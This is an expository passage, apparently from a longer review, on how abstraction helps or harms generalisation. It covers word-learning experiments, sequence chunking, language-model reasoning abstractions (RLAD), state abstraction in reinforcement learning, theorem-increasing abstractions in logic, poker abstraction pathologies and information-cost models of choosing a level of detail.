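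In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested the idea with adults and with children aged three and four. Participants heard an invented word for one or three objects, which were animals, vehicles or vegetables, and then picked out other objects the word applied to. After a single Dalmatian, adults usually extended the word to other dogs but rarely to other animals. After three Dalmatians, they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. They extended it to all dogs after seeing three dogs of different breeds, and to all animals after seeing three different kinds of animal. Children similarly narrowed the word after three Dalmatians, but they were less ready than adults to extend it from one Dalmatian to all dogs.

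Later experiments gave conflicting results about how general the effect is. In 2011, John Spencer and colleagues found that it disappeared when people saw the three examples one after another instead of together. In 2018, Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 participants. They reproduced both sets of results, but found that the difference came from the order of the trials, not the timing of the examples. The narrowing is therefore real, but it depends on how experimenters present the task.

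The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. If a speaker points at whatever animal walks past and says whether it is a fep, three Dalmatians may only mean that Dalmatians are common nearby. The probability of seeing those animals is then the same whatever the word means, so the repetition is no reason to prefer the narrow class. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum found that people took this into account. Learners restricted a word more when a teacher chose the additional examples than when the learners chose them.

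The same is true for someone who has seen mostly robins and wonders whether the rule that birds fly extends to other species. Seeing few other species is evidence for a narrower rule only if the robins were a random sample of birds, not if the person lives in a park full of robins.

### Chunks and variables in sequences

In the examples so far, the possible classes were known in advance. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, built a program that finds its own classes in a sequence of symbols. It learns chunks, which are runs of symbols stored as single units, and variables, which are slots that any of several chunks can fill. For example, from "the cat sleeps" and "the dog sleeps", such a program could learn the pattern "the ... sleeps", with a slot for "cat" or "dog".

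The program makes repeated passes through the sequence, each time dividing it into the largest chunks it has stored and counting how often each chunk follows another. If two neighbours occur together more often than expected by chance, it joins them into a longer chunk. If several chunks occur between the same two neighbours, it groups them into a variable and stores the whole pattern, with the variable between the neighbours, as a new chunk. The next pass starts with these additions, so the program can build patterns out of earlier patterns, adding one layer of abstraction at a time.

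Wu and colleagues compared the full program, which learns both chunks and variables, with a version that learns only chunks and with LZ78, a standard compression method. On samples of speech to children, the full program reduced the text to 36 percent of its original length in units, compared with 51 percent for the chunks-only version and 38 percent for LZ78. On books, film subtitles and a general collection of British English, LZ78 produced shorter sequences (39 to 41 percent, compared with 50 to 63 percent for the full program), but its dictionary was three to six times as large. Variables also took up some space, and the full program had a larger dictionary than the chunks-only version on three of the four collections.

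As the program adds layers, its chunks cover longer stretches of the sequence, so it needs fewer of them to describe the whole. But the chunks also have more unfilled slots, and a slot doesn't record which of its possible contents occurred. If a slot can hold any of three equally likely colours, remembering only the pattern leaves log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, unknown. A pattern with three such slots fits 27 possible sequences.

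Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between compression and distortion. They measure distortion by how complex and deeply nested the variables are, which is related to the detail that a pattern leaves out. They don't count recall errors or bad decisions, so their curve doesn't show how many mistakes each additional layer would cause.

With more layers, the program also predicted new sequences better, assigning them a higher probability. The version with only chunks improved too, but it levelled off at a lower probability, and the gap between the two widened with each layer. This supports the claim that higher levels transfer further, at least when the new sequences contain patterns the program has learned; a slot for "cat" or "dog" doesn't help it predict a text about the weather.

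Wu and colleagues then compared the program with people. They asked 112 participants to memorise and reproduce sequences of 12 colours. For 40 trials, one group saw the same sequence every time. The other group saw sequences with nine fixed colours and three positions where any of three colours could appear. Both groups then saw new sequences, in which the fixed colours were in a different order but the same three colours filled the variable positions.

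The group that had practised with variable positions recalled the new sequences faster. They may have learned the variable and reused it, but they had also had more practice with sequences that changed from trial to trial, which could account for part of the difference. The correlation between the program's predictions and recall times was 0.86 during training and 0.70 on the new sequences. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, similarly interprets related experiments as showing that people use abstract patterns to compress what they remember and transfer those patterns to new sequences.

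Wu and colleagues tested language models by giving them the earlier sequences as text and measuring the probability the models assigned to each new one. People and the two chunking programs did better on the new sequences after practice with the variable. GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did about equally well after either kind of practice. In the training phase, however, the language models' probabilities matched human recall times better than the other models' did. The comparison covers models from 2019 to 2024 and a single task with strings of letters, so it does not show whether newer models have the same weakness.

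### Training language models to propose abstractions

Language models can also learn to write down abstractions before solving a problem. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to propose short pieces of advice about a mathematics problem, which they call reasoning abstractions, and another to solve the problem with that advice. One problem involves sets of divisors of 2025 whose least common multiple is 2025. The advice is to describe each divisor by its exponents in the prime factorisation, then look for sets that contain the largest exponent of each prime. The same method would work for many other numbers.

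Qu and colleagues had a stronger model, o4-mini, write examples of advice, and removed any that revealed the answer or did not help a weaker model. They then used reinforcement learning to improve both the model that writes advice and the model that solves problems. The advice writer's reward was the solver's success rate with its advice. The solver earned a reward only for correct answers to problems that came with advice, because otherwise it could have learned to ignore the advice.

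They compared the result with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that does not use abstractions. Both methods started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of competition problems, of which DeepScaleR is the hardest.

| Model and condition | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR Hard | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no advice | 33.75 | 20.21 | 86.41 |
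| Original model, with advice | 36.25 | 22.14 | 78.01 |
| DAPO, no advice | 37.92 | 21.67 | 86.41 |
| RLAD, no advice | 38.04 | 23.54 | 87.25 |
| RLAD, with advice | 42.45 | 24.84 | 88.35 |

RLAD with advice scored two to five percentage points higher than DAPO without it. On AIME 2025, this is a relative improvement of 12 percent, or 27 percent when counting only the best of four pieces of advice. Qu and colleagues claim an average improvement of 44 percent over DAPO on that test, which these results don't support. The abstractions also did not produce the gain over DAPO by themselves. When RLAD was not trained on easy problems first, it scored 37.50 on AIME 2025, about the same as DAPO.

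The original model did worse with advice on AMC 2023, where it already solved most problems. This is negative transfer, because advice that helps a trained solver can distract an untrained one. *MathAdv* (2026) reports a similar difference between models on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hints in ordinary language could help general-purpose models but interfere with models that specialise in formal proofs.

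RLAD writes new advice for each problem, so these scores don't show that a single piece of advice works for many problems. The ability to find a useful description carries over instead. Another experiment by Qu and colleagues comes closer to testing reuse. For each of 37 classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech or fake auction bids, o4-mini wrote ten abstractions, and GPT-4o-mini then applied each one to new cases. Average accuracy rose from 50 percent without an abstraction to 68 percent with one. But the average abstraction lowered accuracy on six of the tasks, including one about whether water was safe to drink, where accuracy fell from 65 percent to 38 percent.

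Advice from the small trained model also helped another solver, o4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent. Qu and colleagues suggest that different pieces of advice lead a solver to try different strategies, whereas repeated attempts without advice tend to be similar. With the same number of attempts on AIME 2025, RLAD solved 71 percent of the problems at least once and DAPO solved 65 percent. With the largest number of attempts, they solved 87 and 82 percent.

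Qu and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated it, but others have tried related methods. Gao et al. (2026), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to reason about school mathematics problems in abstract form, which reduced the loss in accuracy when testers altered the problems. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned a single "attack" action in a dungeon game, which combined picking up a wand, aiming it and shooting. The agent could reuse such abstractions in new levels without relearning them, but agents that store abstractions also have to decide how much detail to keep.

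### When help during training transfers

RLAD's solver did slightly better than DAPO even without advice. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when a model can learn from a hint and later do without it. The model's success rate without the hint, p, is at least p_h × e^(−ρ), where p_h is its success rate with the hint. To calculate ρ, one takes each correct solution the model writes with the hint, divides its probability with the hint by its probability without it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios.

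Suppose a model succeeds 80 percent of the time with a hint. If ρ is 0.5, it must succeed at least 49 percent of the time without the hint. If ρ is 2, that minimum falls to 11 percent. A hint that gives away the solution tends to have a high ρ, because the model would rarely have written that solution on its own. A hint transfers better when it makes the model more likely to succeed with solutions it could have found without the hint.

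Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on the benefits of training with hints. *H$^2$R* (2026) reports that a model trained with intermediate solutions as hints answered 39 percent of problems correctly without hints, 8.7 points more than a model trained without them. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), models that received either pseudocode or the name of the key idea reached the same level of memorisation after 60 to 70 training steps, compared with 170 without hints. They did about as well as the model without hints on problems similar to the training examples, but worse on problems that differed more from them.

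Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. *The Generalization Spectrum* compares models that have memorised their training examples equally well, which gives the model without hints more than twice as many training steps. With the same number of steps, the models with hints might still do better. But even the more abstract of the two hints, which names the key idea, did not make the models better at distant problems, possibly because a model given the hint does not have to work out for itself when the idea applies.

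## How a coarse description leads to wrong decisions

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people learned a general rule and kept using it after it stopped being useful. Each problem gives the sizes of three jars, A, B and C, and a target amount of water to measure out. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solver can fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 6 = 100. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves all the practice problems.

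Later problems also have a shorter solution. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness that reused the task, lists one in which jars A, B and C hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The practised rule, B − A − 2C, gives 20, but so does A − C. When the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25, the practised rule gives 42, and the solver has to find A − C.

Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) describes Luchins's results for a group of college freshmen. The students were given six practice problems, then two problems that allowed either a long or a short method, one that required the short method, and two more that allowed either. On the first two problems after practice, 77 percent of the solutions used the long method. On the last two, more than 60 percent still did, even though the problem in between had required the short one. In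 frequently quoted figures for Luchins's experiments, 64 percent of people who had practiced failed the problem that required the short method, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

People who apply B − A − 2C to jars of 28, 76 and 3 misapply the rule, because they assume something false about the problem. This is a more serious error than using the rule for jars of 23, 49 and 3, where a shorter method also works but the rule still gives the right answer. Using it there is inefficient at most. Shulman doubts that it is even inefficient, because a practised person applies the rule in a few seconds and might need longer to look for a shortcut.

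Habits can persist even when the shortcut is familiar and clearly saves effort. Shulman let ten hungry rats learn a direct path to food, then used a harness to force them along a zigzag path about fifty times. When he removed the harness, they took the zigzag path far more often than before the forced runs.

In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) found that extra practice with problems that share one solution made people do worse on the task. Shulman reports that Luchins's participants also stuck to the long method more when they had to hurry. People are most drawn to a coarse rule when a decision is urgent, which is also when they are least likely to notice that it doesn't fit.

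The formula B − A − 2C treats all three-jar problems alike, whatever their numbers. The solver can still see the numbers and could notice the easier sum. According to a summary of later research in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who think aloud keep starting with the wrong jar even while they search for another method. Eye-tracking also suggests that people who never find the short method keep looking at the parts of the old one.

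### Merged situations that need different actions

If a hiker represents a dry bridge and the same bridge flooded as a single state, and can't look again at the details, the hiker has to do the same thing in both cases. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) prove a general version of this in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. If one way of grouping states allows a better policy than another, the worse grouping must merge at least two states that the better one separates and in which the better policy acts differently.

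Merging the two states can make the agent choose the action that suits the less common one. Suppose the bridge floods on one evening in ten. Crossing it when it is flooded does harm equivalent to 20 lost hours, and waiting when it is dry wastes one hour. A hiker who always crosses loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 hours per evening, and one who always waits loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 hours. With a single state for the bridge, the better policy is to wait, which is wrong on nine evenings out of ten. A hiker who could tell the two states apart would avoid both losses.

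An agent can sometimes use memory to make up for a detail its abstraction leaves out. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which two actions lead from a starting state to two different states. The abstraction merges these states, even though the next action has different results in each. An agent that considers only its current abstract state can't tell which of the two it is in, but it could if it remembered its first action. The merged states also no longer form a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Many planning and learning methods rely on that assumption.

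Merging can be harmless if the dropped details never affect the right choice. A hiker, for example, loses nothing by ignoring the colour of the bridge. Vereecken and colleagues therefore look for the coarsest grouping that still allows the best policy. Any further merging makes the best available policy worse.

### Five ways of grouping states

If an agent still has to work out which actions are best, it is not safe to merge two states just because the same action is best in both. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five ways of grouping states, each at least as coarse as the one before. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each one guarantees.

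The table gives their results for two ways of finding a policy. A planner is given the abstract model and calculates a policy from it. Q-learning starts without a model and estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, adjusting the estimate after every step.

| What the grouping preserves | When two states can share a class | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Every action brings the same reward and leads to the same classes with the same probabilities | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
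| Action values under every policy | Every action has the same long-term value, whichever policy the agent follows afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Every action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | The same action is best and has the same value | Optimal | May not converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
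| The best action only | The same action is best | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The first three groupings keep every guarantee in the table. The fourth loses only the guarantee that Q-learning converges. It can merge two states in which an inferior action has different values, such as a wrong turn that adds two minutes in one place and thirty in another. Q-learning's estimate for that action then depends on how often the agent visits each place, which changes as the agent learns. If the agent's behaviour stays fixed, the estimates converge.

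The fifth grouping can mislead a planner even though it merges only states with the same best action. Suppose a hiker can take a northern path for 5 minutes to a spot 1 minute west of camp, or a southern path for 2 minutes to a spot 60 minutes west of camp. The best move from either spot is to walk east, so the fifth grouping merges them. The northern route takes 6 minutes in total and the southern route takes 62. But the abstract model has one travel time to camp for both spots. If that time is the average, 30.5 minutes, the model predicts 35.5 minutes for the northern route and 32.5 for the southern one, so the planner chooses the southern route, which takes 56 minutes longer.

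Any other single distance would lead to the same mistake, because the planner adds it to both routes. The abstraction can still represent the best policy, which is to go north and then east, but a planner can't derive that policy from the abstract model. Walsh and colleagues note that searching directly among policies, without calculating values, may still work.

Walsh and colleagues also show how much detail each grouping can leave out. In their grid world, a state consists of a column, a row, a colour and a counter. Two of the actions change only the colour or the counter, and the penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour. The agent has to keep track of the colour to preserve the optimal value of every action, even though the colour affects only the penalty for an action the agent should never take. It needs only the row and column to preserve the best action and its value,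 and only the column to preserve the best action alone.

If the colour and the counter have ten possible values each, there are 100 full states for every position on the grid. The third grouping reduces these to ten and the fourth to one. The fifth also merges different rows, but a planner that uses it gets a suboptimal policy. The fourth is therefore the coarsest of the five that guarantees optimal planning.

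Applying the third or fourth grouping requires knowing the optimal values, which usually means solving the original problem first. Walsh and colleagues accept this extra work when an agent can reuse the result. Their program solves several source tasks, keeps every feature that matters in at least one of them, and ignores the others in new tasks. If it has solved only a few source tasks, or the new task is unusual, it may ignore a feature that matters in the new task.

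### How much approximate merging can cost

Exact groupings have another practical weakness, which is that two situations are rarely identical in the required way. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study what happens when an agent merges states that are only similar. In one version, two states can share a class if the optimal values of every action differ by at most ε. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent that plans optimally with the merged states loses no more than

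2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward is worth for each step the agent has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. If no reward is greater than 1, the most an agent can earn is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent can't lose more than that, so a bound of 20 gives no information, even though an error of 0.1 is only one percent of the largest possible value.

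The proof shows how such a small error can become so large:

- Merging changes the estimated value of an action by up to ε / (1 − γ), or 1 in this example, because each estimate builds on later estimates that are also slightly wrong.
- The agent may overestimate a poor action by 1 and underestimate the best one by 1, so a single choice can cost it up to 2.
- It can make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by 1 / (1 − γ), or 10.

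The bound is useful only when ε is below (1 − γ) / 2, which is 0.05 here. An error of 0.01 gives a maximum loss of 2, a fifth of the largest possible value. The error must be much smaller for agents that look further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and ε has to be at most 0.001 for the bound to limit the loss to a fifth of that.

The bound describes the worst case, and an agent whose merged states all have the same best action may lose much less. In simulations, Abel and colleagues found that approximate merging could shrink problems with limited loss of performance. But a designer who wants a guarantee has to merge far more cautiously than a small ε might suggest.

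Abel and colleagues also give a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. Requiring these to match exactly is the strictest condition in the table above, but the guarantee for an approximate match is much weaker. The bound grows with the number of states. For 100 states, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 18,020, while the maximum value is again 10. Here ε measures something different than in the earlier bound, so the two bounds aren't directly comparable. Still, the safest condition for exact matches need not be the safest for approximate ones.

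### A different goal or new information

All these guarantees assume that the rewards stay the same. Suppose a delivery robot earns the same reward for every parcel, and red and blue parcels are equally easy to carry. Even the strictest grouping in the table lets the robot treat the two colours as the same. If a new customer pays only for red parcels, the robot can't choose the right ones, because its grouping ignores colour.

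Vereecken and colleagues try to avoid this problem by describing states in terms of outcomes, which are events that could affect reward in a family of tasks. In one example, the outcomes are stepping onto a green tile and stepping onto a red one. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes in both, even if the states belong to different tasks. Each task assigns its own weights to the outcomes. A green tile adds 10 points in both of their example tasks, but a red tile subtracts 10 points in the first and 1 in the second.

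An agent could use the same description in both tasks but might need a different policy in each. Suppose it can reach a green tile in two steps by crossing a red one, or in six steps by going around. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth −10 + 9 = −1 in the first task, and the detour about 5.9. In the second task, the short route is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so an agent that still takes the detour loses about 2.1 points. The guarantee of optimal transfer that Vereecken and colleagues prove therefore requires both tasks to have the same weights. The designer also has to include every outcome that might matter, since a description based on red and green tiles may merge states that differ only in their distance from a blue tile.

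The guarantee's second condition is that a sequence of actions fixed in advance must do as well as a policy that responds to events along the way. Vereecken and colleagues construct roughly the following case, where this condition fails. In both tasks, the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or go through a door. In the first task, the door leads to two levers that each give an average reward of 1. In the second task, one lever gives 2 and the other gives nothing, and the agent can see which is which once it has gone through the door.

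The tasks look the same to an agent that has to choose all its actions in advance, because every sequence of actions yields an average reward of 1. The abstraction therefore merges the two starting states. An agent trained on the first task may learn to take the certain reward, which is as good as any other option there. In the second task, it would get 1 instead of the 2 it could get by looking at the levers. The goal is the same in both tasks, but the abstraction leaves out that the agent will learn something useful before its next choice. Vereecken and colleagues call the case pathological and don't claim that it is common.

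One experiment used 660 small grid tasks with a total of 2,544 states, of which only 370 were distinct when compared over sequences of up to six actions. Shortening the horizon to three actions reduced this to 217. The only outcome in these tasks was reaching the goal, so every state more than three steps from it looks the same to an agent with the shorter horizon, whichever direction the goal lies in. The coarser description makes it easier to reuse behaviour, but no longer guarantees that the behaviour is optimal.

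Vereecken and colleagues limit the harm by using the short-sighted description only inside skills. A controller that sees the full state decides when to start a skill and can also choose single actions. The researchers tested this in Lightworld, a game where an agent moves through rooms with doors, locks and keys. The skills did not speed up learning in two-room tasks but helped most in five-room tasks, where only agents with outcome-based skills had a positive average score. In larger tasks, skills learned in two-room tasks worked almost as well as skills learned at that size. However, the agents received perfect predictions of future outcomes, which a real agent would have to learn to make. The research dates from 2018 to 2021, although the paper appeared in 2026.

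### Abstract proofs with no concrete counterpart

A coarse description can also lead to false conclusions in logic. In *A Theory of Abstraction* (1992), Fausto Giunchiglia and Toby Walsh define an abstraction as a mapping from one formal system to another, and classify abstractions by how they change which statements can be proved. In a theorem-increasing abstraction, every statement that can be proved in the detailed system can also be proved in the abstract one, but the abstract system may also prove statements that have no proof in the detailed system.

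For example, suppose a detailed system contains three statements:

- Every dry bridge can take a hiker across.
- No flooded bridge can take a hiker across.
- The north bridge is flooded.

A hiker may know that dry bridges can be crossed and that the north bridge is flooded. If an abstraction replaces both "dry bridge" and "flooded bridge" with "bridge", these facts become "every bridge can be crossed" and "the north bridge is a bridge". Together they imply that the hiker can cross the north bridge. Each step is valid, but the proof fails when the details are restored, because the original rule applied only to dry bridges.

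The second statement becomes "no bridge can take a hiker across", which contradicts the first, although the original three statements were consistent. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the abstract system could also prove that the hiker is already in camp.

Theorem-increasing abstractions are still useful because anything provable in the detailed description remains provable in the abstract one. As with abstract plans, if a complete search finds no abstract proof, then no detailed proof exists. A reasoner who finds an abstract proof may still have to backtrack when restoring the details.

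Giunchiglia and Walsh also describe theorem-decreasing abstractions, which have the opposite weakness. Everything provable in the abstract system is also provable in the detailed one, but some detailed theorems are lost. If "bridge" inherits only the rules that hold for both dry and flooded bridges, the hiker will draw no false conclusions about crossing, but will also be unable to prove that a dry bridge is safe. A designer can therefore choose whether to risk drawing false conclusions or missing true ones.

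If an abstraction makes neither kind of error, a statement is provable in the detailed system exactly when its translation is provable in the abstract one. This limits how much the abstraction can simplify. Suppose a program can translate detailed statements into abstract ones. If a program could also decide which abstract statements are provable, the two together could decide which detailed statements are provable. So if no program can decide provability in the detailed system, no program can decide it in the abstract system either.

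### When a finer description makes a strategy worse

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh et al., 2009) showed that, in games, a more detailed description does not always make an agent's decisions safer. The examples above suggest that it would, since a finer description leaves fewer differences to overlook. Poker programs of the time grouped similar hands or removed some of the possible bets, calculated an equilibrium for the smaller game, and used the resulting strategy in the full one. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Researchers had assumed that a less abstract game would yield a stronger strategy.

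Waugh and colleagues tested this assumption on a version of poker small enough to calculate each strategy's exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses on average against an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. Some finer abstractions produced more exploitable strategies than coarser ones, both when the researchers changed how finely the program distinguished cards and when they changed which bets it considered.

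A simpler game shows how more detail can do harm. Both players see how a coin lands. The first player can decline to play and lose no points, or name a side. The opponent then names a side without hearing the first player's choice. The first player wins 3 points if they are right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 2 points otherwise. Since the opponent can see the coin, the first player should always decline.

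Suppose a program plans the first player's strategy with a coarse model in which neither player can see the coin. If both guess at random, the first player is right and the opponent wrong a quarter of the time, so the first player's average result is 3 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.75. The program correctly declines.

A finer model might let the first player see the coin but still make the opponent guess. The first player is then always right and the opponent is wrong half the time, so playing earns an average of 0.5 points per round. The program therefore plays every round, but a real opponent can also see the coin, names the correct side each time and wins 2 points. Although the finer model is closer to the real game, its strategy relies on a weakness that the real opponent doesn't have.

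This complicates the idea of a smooth trade-off between simplicity and performance. Vereecken and colleagues prove that a finer grouping allows every policy that a coarser one allows, so adding detail never makes the best available policy worse. In the coin game, the first player can still decline after the refinement, but the program no longer selects that strategy because the model rates a worse one higher. Similarly, a camper who keeps a separate record for every fishing spot could make better choices with enough data, but may make worse ones after only a few casts.

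So performance may not improve steadily as detail is added, even when the best possible performance does. Waugh and colleagues did find one case in which refining the player's view of the game can't make the equilibrium strategy more exploitable, which is when the model simplifies only that view and gives the opponent the full, detailed game. But the program must then consider everything a fully informed opponent could do, which takes much of the computation that abstraction was meant to save.

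## Choosing a level when information is costly

An agent can do worse by using too little detail, and sometimes by using too much. One way to choose a level is to take into account the resources that information requires. A finer description is then worth using only if the improvement in the agent's decisions outweighs the resources needed for the extra information.

### The animal game

*Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification* (Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun, 2019) introduces the choice of level with a guessing game. A player sees a photograph of one of 12 animals, such as a Rottweiler or a corn snake. The animals form six categories of two (dogs, cats, snakes, lizards, frogs and salamanders), and the categories form three super-categories (mammals, reptiles and amphibians). The player can name the animal, its category or its super-category. A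 more precise correct answer earns a larger reward, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂n bits. The last three columns of the table show how much a player with only a given number of bits of information about the photograph earns on average from each kind of answer.

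| Answer | Bits needed | Pay if correct | With 3.6 bits | With 2.6 bits | With 1.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 3.6 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Category | 2.6 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Super-category | 1.6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

A player with 2.6 bits, for example, knows that the animal is a dog but has to guess which of two breeds it is. Answering "dog" pays $0.80, while guessing the breed pays $1 half the time. A player with 1.6 bits knows only that the animal is a mammal and does best to say "mammal". The best level therefore becomes coarser as information becomes scarcer. It also depends on the payoffs. Someone who knows that the animal is a dog should name the breed only if they are more than 80 percent sure of it, because "dog" pays 80 percent as much as the correct breed.

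### A price for each bit

The table assumes that the player's bits determine one level completely and give no information about the level below. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) derives a rule that doesn't need this assumption. The agent starts with a default behaviour, which is a probability for each action, and changes these probabilities after looking at the situation. The penalty for this change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

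An agent that meets many different situations can also choose its default so that the changes stay small. The average cost of the changes is the sum of two terms. One is the mutual information between situations and actions, and the other is the divergence between the default and the agent's average behaviour. The agent can reduce the second term to zero by making its average behaviour the default. It then has to maximise

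E[U(w, a)] − (1/β) × I(W; A)

E[U(w, a)] is the average utility of taking action a in situation w. I(W; A) is the mutual information, the information cost defined earlier. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way everywhere and high if each situation has its own action. An agent therefore needs little information to use one action that works fairly well in many situations, and in doing so it treats those situations as the same.

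Each bit of information the agent uses counts as a loss of 1/β units of utility. As β grows towards infinity, this loss shrinks to zero and the agent takes the best action in every situation. As β falls to zero, the loss becomes so large that the agent uses no information and takes the same action everywhere, choosing whichever works best on average.

An agent or its designer can find the best behaviour with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which repeats two steps:

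- For each situation, multiply the default probability of every action by 2^(βU), where U is the action's utility in that situation, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
- Average these new probabilities over all situations and use the average as the next default.

Genewein and colleagues note that the procedure always converges to the single best value, provided the first default gives every action some probability.

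Suppose a bit costs 20 cents in the animal game, so that β is 5 bits per dollar. The correct exact name then gets a weight of 2⁵ = 32, and each of the 11 wrong ones gets 2⁰ = 1. If the player starts with all exact names equally likely, the average weight is 43/12, or 3.58, for exact names, compared with 3.50 for categories and 3.33 for super-categories. Each round multiplies each level's share of the answers by its average weight, then rescales the shares. If the three levels start with equal shares, exact names rise from 33 percent to 34 percent after one round and 91 percent after a hundred.

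The table shows where the procedure ends up at four prices.

| Price of a bit | Best level | Correct answers | Bits used | Average pay | Pay minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | Super-category | 67% | 0.33 | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| $0.22 | Category | 71% | 1.05 | $0.57 | $0.34 |
| $0.20 | Exact name | 74% | 1.88 | $0.74 | $0.37 |
| $0.10 | Exact name | 99% | 3.46 | $0.99 | $0.64 |

The player should switch from exact names to categories when the price passes about 21 cents, and to super-categories at about 23 cents. Categories are best only in this narrow range, so a small change in price can move the player from one end of the hierarchy to the other.

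Even the best player makes many mistakes, because being certain costs more than it earns. With an average of 1.6 bits per photograph, someone who always names the right super-category earns $0.60. The best strategy earns about $0.68. It mostly gives exact names, and more than a quarter of them are wrong. So an agent with little information can sometimes do better by risking a specific answer than by giving a general one it is sure of.

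### Groups that follow from the payoffs

The rules of the animal game include the levels. Genewein and colleagues wanted to show that groups can also appear when the program receives only a table of payoffs. In their example, a shop's computer sees which of 13 items a customer has bought and recommends another. The best match, such as a laptop sleeve for someone who bought a laptop, is worth 3 units of utility. The best-selling item in the same category, such as computers, is worth 2.2, and the best-selling item in the super-category, such as electronics, is worth 1.6.

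With β at zero, the program makes the same recommendation to everyone. As β rises, the recommendations stay at one level for a while and then change abruptly to a more specific one. With β at 1.3, the program recommends the category's best-seller for all but three of the items, so someone who buys a laptop gets the same recommendation as someone who buys a monitor, although nobody told the program to group the two.

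Genewein and colleagues built the payoffs from the categories, and the program did not measure how similar the items are. Their second example is more informative because its payoffs come from what an animal can do. A predator meets insects, rodents and large cats, each in three sizes. It can hunt the insects and rodents but has to flee from the cats. Different insects call for different hunting methods, whereas one response works equally well for all cats.

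When processing information takes little effort, the predator does best by telling individual insect sizes apart and separating rodents from cats, without distinguishing one cat from another. When choosing among actions takes a lot of effort, the predator no longer hunts insects and rodents differently, so its senses need only separate prey from predators. If seeing takes a lot of effort instead, its senses again mainly separate prey from predators. Genewein and colleagues compared this with a sensor that is equally noisy at every size. When seeing took a lot of effort, that sensor did worse with the same number of bits, because it used some of them on differences that didn't affect the right action.

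This approach has the same aim as the groupings in the previous section that preserve the best action, but it also lets the agent merge situations that call for different actions when telling them apart takes too much information processing. Genewein and colleagues say they have no proof that their procedure finds the best solution when it penalizes information processing in both perception and action.

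### An experiment with ellipses

Lindig-León, Gottwald and Braun adapted the animal game into an experiment to test whether people change levels in this way. Eleven people, including the lead author, watched half-second videos of moving dots, in which some of the dots traced the outline of an ellipse. The 12 possible ellipses ranged from almost a straight line to almost a circle. Participants answered by pressing one of 12 narrow buttons for 1 point, one of six wider buttons for 0.8, or one of three even wider buttons for 0.6.

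The researchers made information harder to get by adding visual noise at three levels and limiting responses to either 5 seconds or 450 milliseconds. Each participant did 600 trials in each of the six conditions. A simple computer program identified all the ellipses correctly, so the noise did not make them ambiguous.

As the task became harder, people chose wider buttons. They were correct about 70 percent of the time with low and medium noise and about 60 percent with high noise. The best player in the animal game also makes many mistakes when each bit of information carries a large penalty, so these error rates alone don't show that people chose badly.

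Lindig-León and colleagues estimated how many bits each person used from how closely their answers depended on the ellipses, then calculated how many points the best strategy would earn with the same number of bits. Participants got about 70 percent of the possible improvement over answering without looking. But each additional bit earned them about as much as it would under the best strategy, 0.22 points on average compared with 0.21.

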